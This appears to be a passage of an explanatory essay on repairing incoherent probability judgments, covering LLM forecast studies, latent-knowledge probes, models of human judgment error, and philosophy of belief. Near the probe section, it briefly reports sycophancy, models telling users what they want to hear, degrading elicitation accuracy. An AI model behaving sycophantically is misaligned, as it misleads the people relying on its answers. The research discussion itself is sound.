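Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, collected 365,100 share-price forecasts from 15 models. In the basic test, a model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The four ranges ran from a large fall to a large rise, and 14 questions covered every combination of them. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by trading $1 tickets at the model's probabilities, as in Amira's Dutch book.

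In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. If tickets paying $1 were priced at these probabilities, someone could buy the first two, sell the third, and make 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents per ticket. The profit per ticket also measures how far the judgments are from coherence. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent, and no smaller change to each would be enough.

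The average profit was 0.2 cents per ticket against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Amira's credences also lose her 20 cents per ticket. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent ones were usually more accurate.

Projection would therefore help some models far more than others. If making 14 answers coherent requires no change larger than 0.002, the squared distance is at most 14 × 0.002², or about 0.00006, so the guaranteed gain is negligible. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one answer has to move by about 0.20 on average, so the gain is at least 0.04, which is still small compared with a total Brier penalty of about 3 for the 14 questions.

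Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to test different ways of asking:

- Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed almost all the incoherence.
- Asking about an event and its complement together reduced it, but pairing less closely related events increased it.
- Adding a news headline or a recommended forecasting procedure increased it.
- Most irrelevant notes also increased it, including one that said the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from notes expressing optimism or an uninformed guess of 70%.

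A model that answers all the questions at once can make its numbers add up, as the students could when related questions were asked together. This makes the forecasts safer to use as prices, but it isn't evidence that they are more accurate.

Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Most of this model's incoherence is therefore not random error that averaging could cancel. Projection has an advantage here because its guarantee doesn't require the errors to be random.

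### How much of the error can repair remove?

*Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) measured error directly, using 1,000 small problems written to have exact answers. In one, a population has four groups of 67, 85, 9 and 79 members. The evidence has a probability of 1/2 in the first group, 9/10 in the second, 1 in the third and 1/2 in the fourth. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a member belongs to one of the first two groups, given the evidence, is 110/158.5, or 0.694. Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities for the options it receives, gave 0.84 when the question asked for this probability directly and 0.97 when it presented a choice between two options.

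Both numbers are for the same event, so projection replaces them with their average, 0.905. This lowers their average squared error by only about 9%, from 0.0487 to 0.0445, because both were too high. For any two such answers, the average squared error is

(gap between the answers)²/4 + (error of their average)².

Repair removes the first part and leaves the second.

The remaining error can be large even when the answers nearly agree. Kev, an open-weight system, gave pairs of answers that were 0.06 apart on average, but the average answer was 0.29 from the correct one. Jev's pairs were 0.19 apart, with an average error of 0.19. Kev's answers agreed more but were less accurate, so a developer shouldn't choose between two systems by this kind of agreement alone.

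Kev did much worse when Chen and Li asked about an event and its complement. Kev's two probabilities summed to about 1.5 on average, and a small Qwen model's summed to 1.8. Projection would lower the total Brier penalty for the two judgments by an average of at least 0.13 for Kev and 0.32 for the Qwen model. Some of the Qwen model's excess seems to come from the answer format. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no", along with their answer codes, reduced the average gap between the sum and 1 from 0.80 to 0.44.

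A better Brier score can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose a wrong answer costs $1 and declining to answer costs 10 cents, so a program should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. In the example above, it would decline at 0.84 and answer at 0.97. It would also answer at the repaired 0.905, but the true probability is 0.694, so answering has an expected cost of 31 cents. Using one of Jev's two original numbers, chosen at random, would have cost 20 cents on average.

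Across all 1,000 problems, averaging Jev's two answers cost 9.9 cents per problem, while choosing between them at random cost 13.4 cents. Using only the direct question cost 9.7 cents, and always declining cost 10. Repair beat a random choice, but a developer who knew which question worked better would not have needed it.

### Rebuilding a probability from its parts

Another way to get coherent numbers is to ask for the probabilities of broad categories, then of the options within each category, and multiply them to rebuild each option's overall probability. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tried this with Jev and with Laya, a much less accurate open model. One test used 1,000 requests to a digital assistant, each with one correct label out of 150, and the labels were grouped into ten broad categories. The table compares the rebuilt probabilities with direct answers. The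 Brier score here covers all the labels, so it can be as high as 2.

| Test | System | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, rebuilt | Brier, direct | Brier, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, 150 labels | Jev | 91.0% | 68.1% | 0.136 | 0.440 |
| Requests, 150 labels | Laya | 23.1% | 44.4% | 0.913 | 0.714 |
| Commands, 60 labels | Jev | 83.3% | 66.9% | 0.245 | 0.455 |
| Commands, 60 labels | Laya | 23.8% | 33.0% | 0.884 | 0.841 |
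| Factual questions, 50 labels | Jev | 72.2% | 60.4% | 0.401 | 0.560 |
| Factual questions, 50 labels | Laya | 28.8% | 34.4% | 0.928 | 0.742 |

Jev lost accuracy mainly because it often chose the wrong broad category. When a user asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev's direct answer gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1. But the data set puts that label under banking. Jev gave the highest probability to the category "utility" and 0 to banking, so multiplying by the category's probability reduced the correct label's probability to 0.

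Laya may have gained from the shorter questions because it handles long lists badly. Reordering the 150 labels changed its direct answer 62% of the time. However, the shorter questions also differed in wording and in the order of options, so Joy's study can't show which change helped.

Unlike projection, rebuilding discards the direct answers, even when they are better. Projecting both sets of probabilities onto a single shared set, with equal weights, would average them. For Jev on the 150 labels, the average would have a Brier score of at most 0.288, halfway between the two scores in the table. That limit still allows a much worse score than the 0.136 of Jev's direct answers. Choosing better weights would again require a record of each method's past errors.

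### Small repairs can change which beliefs count

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, on models' internal activations. These are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in this case statements labelled true, false or neither. For pairs of statements, the probe estimated the probability of each statement and of one given the other.

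For each of the 12 models, no more than 0.21% of the pairs on any topic were exactly coherent. But most pairs needed only small repairs. The typical adjustment was 0.015 for statements about where cities are, 0.052 for the medical uses of drugs, and 0.062 for word definitions.

Dies and colleagues warn that small adjustments can still change results that depend on a threshold. They measure how stable a belief is by counting how often its probability stays above a threshold when the model also considers another statement that it doesn't reject. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the belief's probability given one such statement is 0.62. If repair lowers that probability by 0.05, it falls below the threshold. If many of the probabilities are just above 0.60, the belief could go from very stable to very unstable, but if most are near 0.95, the same repair would change almost nothing.

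The reported adjustment is also a kind of average over nine numbers (the probabilities of true, false and neither for each of three statements), so some of them may change by much more. A developer who turns probabilities into a list of a person's or model's beliefs should therefore count how many beliefs the repair adds or removes, as well as report the average adjustment.

### Is the belief incoherent, or only the measurement?

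A probe's readings are estimates, and Dies and colleagues measured larger departures from coherence in the same models when they used a simpler type of probe. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that when a measured belief breaks a coherence rule, the belief may be incoherent or the method may have misread it.

Researchers compared a model's confidence on a two-step question with its confidence on the second step alone, after giving it the answer to the first. It should be at least as confident about the second step alone, because the whole question can't be answered correctly without it. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model was less confident about the second step alone 31% of the time. When the model rated its own answers, the figure was only 4.9%, but this was because it rated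 almost everything close to 100%. The people who answered 0.5 to every turtle question looked coherent for much the same reason.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives some evidence that strong models have a single belief behind their varied answers. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. For the strongest models, one number per case, inferred from some of the answers, correctly ranked the cases on the others roughly 80% to 95% of the time. A single stated probability gave over 90% of that predictive power.

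Weaker models were harder to predict, and they often required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was framed as a bet. Repair may therefore recover a belief that a strong model's answers express imperfectly, but with a weak model it may produce coherent numbers that don't correspond to any single belief.

Training can also leave fewer contradictions to repair. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found that small models changed their stated probabilities when told what was at stake, even though the evidence was the same. The researchers asked each model for a probability five times without mentioning the stakes, then trained it to keep the average and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. This made the models' decisions substantially more coherent, even in subjects outside the training data. Since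 the training preserves each model's original probabilities, it doesn't correct them when they are wrong.

### Using coherence to find a model's beliefs

If beliefs obey the laws of probability, a researcher might find them by looking for something inside a model that does so too. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a probe on this idea, called contrast-consistent search. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe reads the model's activations for each version and turns them into credences *q* and *q′*. Training minimizes

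(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

without ever using the correct answers.

The first term penalizes incoherence. Hess and Levine show that it equals twice the squared distance from the two credences to the nearest coherent pair. For Amira's credences of 0.5 and 0.1, the squared distance is 0.08, so the term is 0.16. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would be coherent but useless.

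Hess and Levine propose extending the first term to many related claims, several wordings of each, and several probes that read different layers of the model. The probes would then also have to satisfy rules such as the one linking "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B". If no set of probes was close to coherent, the model might not have a belief about those claims, or the probes might have missed it.

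However, a coherent probe can track something other than the model's beliefs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the original formula perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its two credences for each question would sum to 1 and the smaller would be 0, so its penalty would be zero.

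The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it would, using film reviews. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many identified the added word every time. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

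The extra rules that Hess and Levine suggest would exclude many accidental properties, because words inserted at random would soon break the rule for "A or B". The rules wouldn't exclude Alice's opinions if they were coherent, since a probe that read her opinions on every question would obey all the laws of probability.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) answers a similar objection to training models for coherence. It argues that a model has already learned a great deal from its training data, so most coherent falsehoods would conflict with what it has learned and score badly. This is plausible when the truth is the most prominent pattern in the model, but other patterns can be more prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that most such methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when school maths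 problems were given an added feature linked to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

The model's knowledge also can't help when the right answer depends on information the model doesn't have. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A coherence-based method did no better than guessing, because the model was told only to pick the better poem. An AI extracting one person's unusual beliefs faces the same problem, and it would need some of that person's own answers to find them.

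## Should the repair depend on what caused the incoherence?

The repair should depend on the cause if we know the cause well enough to correct for it. Projection uses only the numbers a person states, so it can leave a systematic error in place or make it worse. The alternative, inversion, starts from a model of how beliefs turn into stated judgments and works backwards to the beliefs. It can recover those beliefs given the right model and enough judgments, but it can do worse than projection if the model is wrong.

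### Two ways to read a stated probability

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) compares the problem to surveying. Small errors make a surveyor's angles and distances contradict one another, and the surveyor uses geometry to estimate the true positions. The laws of probability could do the same job for beliefs.

Their model separates the person's underlying coherent probabilities, π, from the stated ones, q. A coherent investigator then describes three things with probability distributions:

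- p(A) is the investigator's own view of how likely the event A is.
- p(π | A) describes what the person tends to believe when A is going to happen and when it isn't.
- p(q | π) describes how far the stated numbers stray from the beliefs.

In the internal approach, the investigator estimates the person's beliefs π from their stated numbers q, using Bayes' theorem: p(π | q) ∝ p(q | π) p(π). In the external approach, the investigator treats the stated numbers as evidence, like a thermometer reading, about an event A in the world, and calculates p(A | q) ∝ p(q | A) p(A).

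Suppose someone gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.3. The first answer is a log-odds of 0.41 for the event. The second implies a probability of 0.7 for the event, a log-odds of 0.85. If both answers have the same typical error and the investigator has no strong expectation about the person's beliefs, the internal estimate is the average of the two log-odds, 0.63, which is a probability of 0.65.

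The external estimate also depends on how good the person's beliefs usually are. Suppose the investigator thinks the event is as likely as not. For events that happen, the investigator expects the person's log-odds to average μ = 1, and for events that don't, −1, with a standard deviation of τ = 1 in both cases. The reporting errors have a standard deviation of σ = 0.2. If q₁ and q₂ are the stated log-odds for the event and its negation, the investigator's log-odds should be

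2μ(q₁ − q₂)/(σ² + 2τ²) = 2 × 1.25/2.04 = 1.23,

which is a probability of 0.77. It is higher than 0.65 because answers like these are much more common before events that happen. In an extreme case that Lindley and colleagues mention, a forecaster always says 0.6 before a rainy day and 0.4 before a dry one. Anyone who knows this should be certain of rain on hearing 0.6.

If Amira's 0.5 and 0.1 were noisy reports of coherent beliefs, the internal estimate of her credence in a pandemic would be 0.75, which matches the binary KL repair. With the settings above, the external estimate would be 0.90, but it would be only 0.26 for an investigator who started from a pandemic probability of 0.04. The external approach is therefore meant to produce an accurate probability, while the internal approach is meant to stay faithful to Amira's own beliefs.

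Lindley and colleagues show that the argument that squared distance suits random errors of equal size is a special case of the internal approach, so projection is also a kind of inversion.

They ask why, if people are incoherent, their method should assume a coherent investigator. They answer that the assumption has to enter somewhere, since otherwise someone would have to repair the investigator's judgments first. A program that applies Bayes' theorem to fixed distributions easily meets this requirement. Choosing the distributions is harder, and the paper leaves open whether people can supply them for realistic problems. Psychologists have since proposed models that could supply p(q | π).

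### Three models of human error

In *Support Theory*, the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. With two options, the judgments always sum to 1. With more, the alternative to each option is a lump such as "one of the other three tribes", which brings less to mind than the three tribes would separately. If each of four tribes has a support of 1 but the lump has only 2, each tribe gets 1/3, and the four judgments sum to 1.33.

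Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), trace errors to memory instead. In their model, called probability theory plus noise, people recall cases and count how many fit the event, but misread each case with probability *d*. If the true share is *p*, the average report is

(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

This pulls every judgment towards 0.5.

In the Bayesian sampler, the model by Zhu and colleagues, the same pull comes from caution about small samples. Someone who recalls N cases, of which S fit the event, reports

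(S + β)/(N + 2β).

The number β acts like a count of imaginary cases added to each side. With β = 1, a person who remembers only one throw at a fairground coconut, a hit, estimates the chance of a hit as 2/3 instead of 1. The average report follows the same formula as in the noise model, with d = β/(N + 2β). With eight remembered cases and β = 1, d is 0.1.

### Undoing the distortion

Suppose an analyst believes that a detained man belongs to the first of four tribes with probability 0.7 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. If *d* is 0.1, the average reports are 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.66 for the first tribe and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.18 for each of the others. The four averages sum to 1.2.

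Projection by squared distance subtracts 0.05 from each report, which gives 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13. Dividing each report by the total instead gives 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. Both methods move the first judgment further from the analyst's belief, because they lower a number that was already too low. Inversion subtracts 0.1 from each report and divides the result by 0.8, which returns exactly 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

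With *n* options, the average reports sum to 1 + (*n* − 2)*d*, so a program can estimate *d* from the total if there are more than two options. With two options, the total is 1 whatever *d* is. For example, when *d* is 0.1, beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 become reports of 0.82 and 0.18. These are already coherent, so projection does not remove the bias.

A program can still estimate *d* by asking about combinations of events. Coherent judgments always satisfy

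P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

In the noise model, each report adds its own *d*, so one *d* is left over. In P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), two *d*s are added and two subtracted, so the total should average zero. Zhu and colleagues recount that Costello and Watts found both patterns in experiments on people's judgments. But both models allow a larger *d* for statements joined by "and" or "or", so a program may need to estimate more than one *d*.

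### What if the model is wrong?

A second analyst might have the same beliefs but make errors by lumping options together, as in support theory. If a group of options always gets a third less support than its members get in total when considered separately, this analyst reports 0.78 for the first tribe and 0.14 for each of the others. These reports sum to about 1.2, as the first analyst's do.

Inverting this version of support theory is the same as binary KL repair, because the lumping multiplies the odds of every option by 1.5 and binary KL repair also multiplies all the odds by a single factor. A developer who thinks lumping caused the incoherence therefore has a reason from psychology to choose binary KL as the distance.

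The table shows the probability of the first tribe, followed by that of each other tribe.

| | Analyst who misreads cases | Analyst who lumps options |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.10 |
| Stated | 0.66, 0.18 | 0.78, 0.14 |
| Squared-distance projection | 0.61, 0.13 | 0.73, 0.09 |
| Division by the total | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.64, 0.12 |
| Inversion of the noise model | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.05 |
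| Inversion of support theory | 0.59, 0.14 | 0.70, 0.10 |

Inverting the correct model of an analyst's errors recovers either analyst's true beliefs exactly, but inverting the wrong model is less accurate than projection. The noise model is wrong for the second analyst, and inverting it puts the first tribe at 0.85, further from the true belief than the stated 0.78.

The wrong inversion also produces coherent numbers, so the mistake can't be seen in the output. Asking another question might not reveal it either. Suppose the first two tribes are friendly. After fitting the second analyst's four answers, the noise model predicts that this analyst will give the friendly camp 0.82, while support theory predicts 0.80 if both camps lose the same share of support. Ordinary random error would easily hide that difference.

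A single correction may also not suit everyone. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) analysed a task in which people's probability estimates were unbiased on average, but found substantial individual biases in both directions, with some estimates too moderate and others too extreme. If someone whose evidence supports 0.8 says 0.9, a correction with a *d* of 0.1 would turn the answer into certainty.

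### Which model fits people?

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the largest contradictions. The intelligence analysts' four-way totals of 1.54 and 1.77 would require *d* values of 0.27 and 0.39. *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, by Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, estimates *d* at between 0.04 and 0.08 in four experiments on weather and future events, and notes that earlier work on the noise model usually assumed about 0.1. A *d* of 0.1 would give a four-way total of only 1.2, so much of the analysts' excess over 1 probably came from something like the unpacking effect.

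Sundh and colleagues wanted to know whether the pull towards 0.5 comes from misreading or from caution. They asked each question three times and compared the average answer, *m*, with how much the answers varied. The noise model predicts a variance of m(1 − m)/N, and the Bayesian sampler predicts a smaller one,

[m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)]/N.

For example, when someone believes an event never happens, the count under the Bayesian sampler is zero every time, so the person always gives the same small number. Under the noise model, the number of misread cases varies between occasions, so the answers vary too. The smaller variance that the Bayesian sampler predicts appeared in all four experiments.

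Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, reanalysed some of the same data, allowing for people's habit of rounding their answers, and found that misreading explained them better. The disagreement has limited consequences for repair. Powell's preferred version of the misreading account treats conditional probabilities like any others, as the Bayesian sampler does, so both accounts lead to the same formula for correcting average reports.

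*Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger challenge. According to *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), 1,451 Americans in that study each made 78 judgments about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win in 2020. Participants' probabilities for the two candidates winning the same state did not reliably sum to 1, even though participants gave the two judgments close together. Neither the noise model nor the Bayesian sampler predicts this, because both move the two judgments towards 0.5 by equal amounts, which would keep their sum at 1.

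Huang and colleagues found that people systematically overestimated probabilities. They proposed a model, based on the mathematics of quantum theory, in which judging one event can change how a person judges the next. It predicted people's answers better than the Bayesian sampler did. If they are right, there may be no single coherent set of beliefs for inversion to recover.

Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same task and told it to answer as people matching 553 of the participants in age, sex, education and region. Its probabilities for the two candidates almost always summed to 1. A developer therefore shouldn't apply a correction fitted to people when a language model is imitating them, or use the imitations to test a correction meant for people.

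### How many judgments does inversion need?

If the model is right, a few dozen questions can be enough to estimate *d*. Sundh and colleagues simulated 100 people who followed the Bayesian sampler and answered 40 questions three times each. Their method recovered *d* with an average error of 0.017. An error of that size would put the probability of the first tribe, for the first analyst, between 0.69 and 0.71 instead of at 0.70.

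Finding out which model a particular person follows is much harder. In the four experiments with real people, only 76 of 323 individuals showed a statistically significant sign of the Bayesian adjustment, although it was clear in each group as a whole. A developer could estimate one *d* for a group and apply it to everyone, but that correction would be wrong for people whose answers are already too extreme.

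Even a perfect estimate of *d* recovers a person's belief only on average. Dividing by 1 − 2*d* removes the bias but magnifies the random error. For example, if someone remembers one successful throw and cautiously puts the chance of success at 2/3, undoing that caution turns the estimate back into certainty.

Suppose someone with a belief of 0.7 draws on eight remembered cases for each answer, with β = 1. A single stated answer has a root-mean-square error of 0.14, and inverting it raises the error to 0.16. Inversion reduces the error only when the program averages at least six independent answers. For a belief of 0.9, where the bias is larger, inverting even a single answer lowers the error from 0.12 to 0.11.

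Independent answers are hard to get because people remember what they said last time. Lindley and colleagues suggest approaching the same event through different questions. In their example, someone gives a 0.7 chance of an energy crisis within ten years. The same person also gives a 0.5 chance that effective new solar power methods will arrive, and puts the chance of a crisis at 0.5 if they do and 0.8 if they don't. These answers imply a 0.65 chance of a crisis, and combining that with the direct answer gives 0.67.

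If all the errors are independent, the combined estimate has a third of the direct answer's variance. But someone who is too worried about oil supplies will probably give too high an answer to every question. If the errors have correlations of 0.5, the combined estimate has two thirds of the direct answer's variance. The estimate is 0.67 in both cases, so a program that assumed independence would get the same number but underestimate its variance by half.

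### When coherence is a sign of accuracy

The cause of incoherence also affects whether we should trust coherent people more. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) asked 45 poker novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts how often certain combinations would appear in 1,000 deals of three cards. Each set of three questions covered every possibility, so the answers should have summed to 1,000. The participants also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls drawn from an urn.

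The researchers measured coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another, because the two are mathematically linked when they come from the same answers. They made 30 comparisons in each group. More coherent people were significantly more accurate in 25 comparisons among novices, 16 among occasional players and 27 among experts, and were never significantly less accurate. Experts were more coherent and more accurate than the others, but poker experience did not explain the link between coherence and accuracy within each group.

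The Bayesian sampler could explain this. With three options, a person's probabilities add up to 1 + d on average. If β = 1, the average total is 1.33 for someone who thinks of one case per question and 1.08 for someone who thinks of ten. The second person's answers also vary less and stay closer to the underlying probabilities. People who think of more cases, perhaps because they have a better memory or try harder, are therefore both more coherent and more accurate.

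This suggests that coherence weighting can pick out people who consider more cases but may miss those who simply know more. If experience corrects a doctor's beliefs without increasing the number of cases the doctor thinks of, the doctor's answers become more accurate but no more coherent. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain an earlier study in which more expert doctors were more accurate but not more coherent. They also simulated a study of 125 economists that had found no link between coherence and accuracy, and calculated that the study had only a 21% chance of detecting the weak link their model predicts.

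Repair can improve accuracy without any theory of the errors. In *Probability bootstrapping*, Osherson, Shafir and colleagues (1997) fitted coherent probability distributions to the judgments of knowledgeable but incoherent people. In two subject areas, the fitted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than the original judgments were. This supports coherent repair in general, but it doesn't show that inversion would have done better than projection.

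Inversion also can't correct a mistaken belief. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of someone whose underlying probabilities for a fair coin are 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. With a *d* of 0.1, that person would report 0.58 and 0.42 on average. Inverting the noise model restores the 0.6 and 0.4, which represent the person's beliefs more faithfully but are further from the true probability of 0.5.

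## Does the repaired output still represent what the person believes?

The repaired credences represent what a person believes only if that person has a coherent opinion. If Amira's real credences are 0.5 in a pandemic and 0.1 in no pandemic, then the repaired credences of 0.7 and 0.3 only approximate her beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether people like Amira have a coherent opinion, and the answer affects what the World Health Organization could honestly publish under her name.

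### Faulty reports and incoherent beliefs

People can give clashing judgments because they misreport coherent beliefs, such as by typing 0.5 when they mean 0.95, or because the beliefs themselves are incoherent. Pettigrew considers only the second case, so his methods give Amira a new opinion rather than recovering one she already had.

Lindley and colleagues' internal approach makes the opposite assumption, that a coherent opinion lies beneath the reports. The best argument for it is that reports vary even when beliefs probably don't, as when someone puts the chance of rain at 60% and then, a minute later, at 65%. If that variation is reporting error, a repair that removes it could represent the person's beliefs more faithfully than their own words do, though it would need a good model of those errors.

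Amira's numbers could also be accurate and coherent if the system has misread what they mean. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* describes an urn of ten balls, between three and seven of which are black. Someone who knows only this might pay up to £3 for a ticket that pays £10 if a ball drawn at random is black, but refuse to sell the same ticket for less than £7.

Suppose Amira's 0.5 and 0.1 are likewise the most she would pay for $1 tickets on a pandemic and on no pandemic. She would then sell a pandemic ticket only for $0.90 or more, because selling it for $0.90 has the same payoffs as buying a ticket on no pandemic for $0.10. Nobody could make her lose money for certain, since that would require her to sell the tickets for $0.50 and $0.10. Her opinion would be that the chance of a pandemic is between 0.5 and 0.9, and a repair to 0.70 would add precision she doesn't have. A system could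 check whether her numbers are only buying prices by also asking for her lowest selling price.

A case from Egan (2021), *Fragmented Models of Belief*, is harder to explain with a single hidden opinion. Lucille has seen *The Sound of Music*. If asked to name the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. If asked whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Belief doesn't require active reflection (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so we can ask what Lucille believed before anyone mentioned the film. A high credence in "Gretl" explains only her second answer, and a low one explains only her first. Neither answer is a slip, so correcting her reports wouldn't help.

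### Beliefs as the best interpretation

Interpretivists hold that a person's beliefs are the ones we would attribute to them to make the most sense of their words and actions. If this is right, 0.7 and 0.3 could be Amira's real credences even though she has never given those numbers.

The philosopher Donald Davidson's argument for this view begins with how we explain actions. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, he describes a man who throws a branch off a park path into a hedge so that nobody trips on it. On the way home, the man realises that the branch may stick out of the hedge, so he gets off his tram, goes back and returns it to the path. We can make sense of his return only by attributing to him a belief and a desire that make it reasonable: he thinks the branch is dangerous in the hedge, and he wants to remove the danger. Davidson concludes that we can attribute beliefs and desires to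 people only if we see them as at least partly rational.

Daniel Dennett's version requires more of the interpreter. According to the course notes *Some Thoughts on Dennett*, we explain a complex system by attributing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Without some limit, an interpreter following this rule could replace Amira's opinion altogether. An expert on influenza ought to know that pandemics are rare, so an interpreter might attribute a credence of 0.04 to someone who has just said 0.5.

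David Lewis and Patrick Maher applied interpretivism to credences. For Maher, a person's credences are the ones that, together with their desires, make the best sense of their preferences. Konek proposes a version that starts from comparisons, such as "a pandemic is more likely than no pandemic". The person's credences are the numbers that support these comparisons most strongly. If several sets of numbers do so equally well, the person's credences are the most rational of those sets.

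Amira is more confident in a pandemic than in no pandemic, but that comparison fits every coherent credence in a pandemic between 0.5 and 1. To narrow the range, we could ask her to compare each possibility with drawing a red ball from an urn of 100, for every possible number of red balls. By her stated credences, a pandemic is as likely as drawing red when 50 balls are red, and no pandemic is as likely as drawing red when 10 are. No coherent credences fit all her answers. Konek allows for this by letting support come in degrees, and two of the definitions he suggests measure support by a distance between sets of comparisons. If we simply count the comparisons that change, every repair that puts her credence in a pandemic between 0.5 and 0.9 changes about 40 of them, so the count doesn't single out one repair. A developer who adopts interpretivism therefore still has to choose a distance.

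Hájek objects that acting as if a theory were true of you doesn't make it true. In his example, a theory that attributes your preferences to warring voodoo spirits might fit your behaviour, but that wouldn't mean there were spirits inside you. An interpretivist can reply that credences, unlike spirits, show why the person's choices were reasonable. This reply works well for people whose choices fit one coherent set of credences, but less well for Amira, because any single coherent set gets some of her choices wrong.

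Interpretivism is the strongest argument that repair is faithful, but Davidson's version doesn't justify removing every contradiction. He accepts that people sometimes believe things because they want them to be true, or act against their better judgment. His interpreter only needs to find enough rationality to make sense of a person, and can make sense of Amira's two numbers even though they don't add up to 1.

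### Coherence as an ideal

De Bona and Staffel accept the psychological evidence that people often have incoherent credences, and they treat coherence as an ideal that people can approach. According to Pettigrew, someone might fall short of it because the calculations are too hard, because coherence is not worth the effort, or because they considered each possibility separately and never thought about how the possibilities are related.

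An ideal that nobody reaches can still be useful if getting closer to it brings a benefit. De Bona and Staffel identify one such benefit, which is a smaller guaranteed loss from betting. If each bet's stake is at most $1, the most that someone can be guaranteed to lose, in dollars, equals the smallest total change that would make their credences coherent. Amira needs a total change of 0.4, so her maximum guaranteed loss is 40 cents. Any step towards coherence that reduces the change she needs also reduces that loss.

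On this view, 0.7 and 0.3 describe a better state of mind close to Amira's. Presenting them as her opinion would hide that she isn't in that state, which matters to anyone deciding how much to rely on her.

A system might be able to reason from Amira's beliefs without repairing them first. Staffel has shown how to extend incoherent credences without making them more incoherent. Suppose the ministry wants Amira's credence in a claim that is true exactly when a pandemic comes, such as "hospitals will have to open their pandemic wards". Any credence from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave her possible sure loss at 40 cents, but 0.3 would raise it to 60 cents. The system can therefore reject 0.3 without deciding what Amira's credence in a pandemic should have been.

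The ideal applies only to something that has beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that a toaster isn't irrational, because the standards of rationality don't apply to it. They argue that a language model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs either, since its internal states need only match the text, whether or not the text is true. Further training that rewards truthful answers could turn some of those states into beliefs. If a model has no beliefs, repairing its numbers may make them more useful, but there are no beliefs for the result to represent or misrepresent.

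### One person, several sets of credences

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. When asked which way is north, Lewis points at right angles to the street if he is standing in it, and along the track if he is on the train. He acts on one consistent map in the street and another on the train, and never as if he thought Princeton had an impossible geometry.

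Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented, meaning that he had separate sets of consistent beliefs that guided him at different times. Projection would misrepresent him. If he gave each of the three claims a credence of 1, the repair would lower each to 2/3, because at most two of them can be true. But Lewis was never in doubt about which way to point. He was also sure, in both sets of beliefs, that the street and the railway were parallel, so a faithful account would not lower his credence in that claim.

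Fragmentation also explains Lucille's answers, because a person can have information that is available for one purpose and not for another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare this to a phone book. A book sorted by name contains the same listings as one sorted by number, but only the second makes it easy to find out who has a particular number. They describe a person's beliefs with an access table, which lists the information available in each kind of situation. Amira's might look like this:

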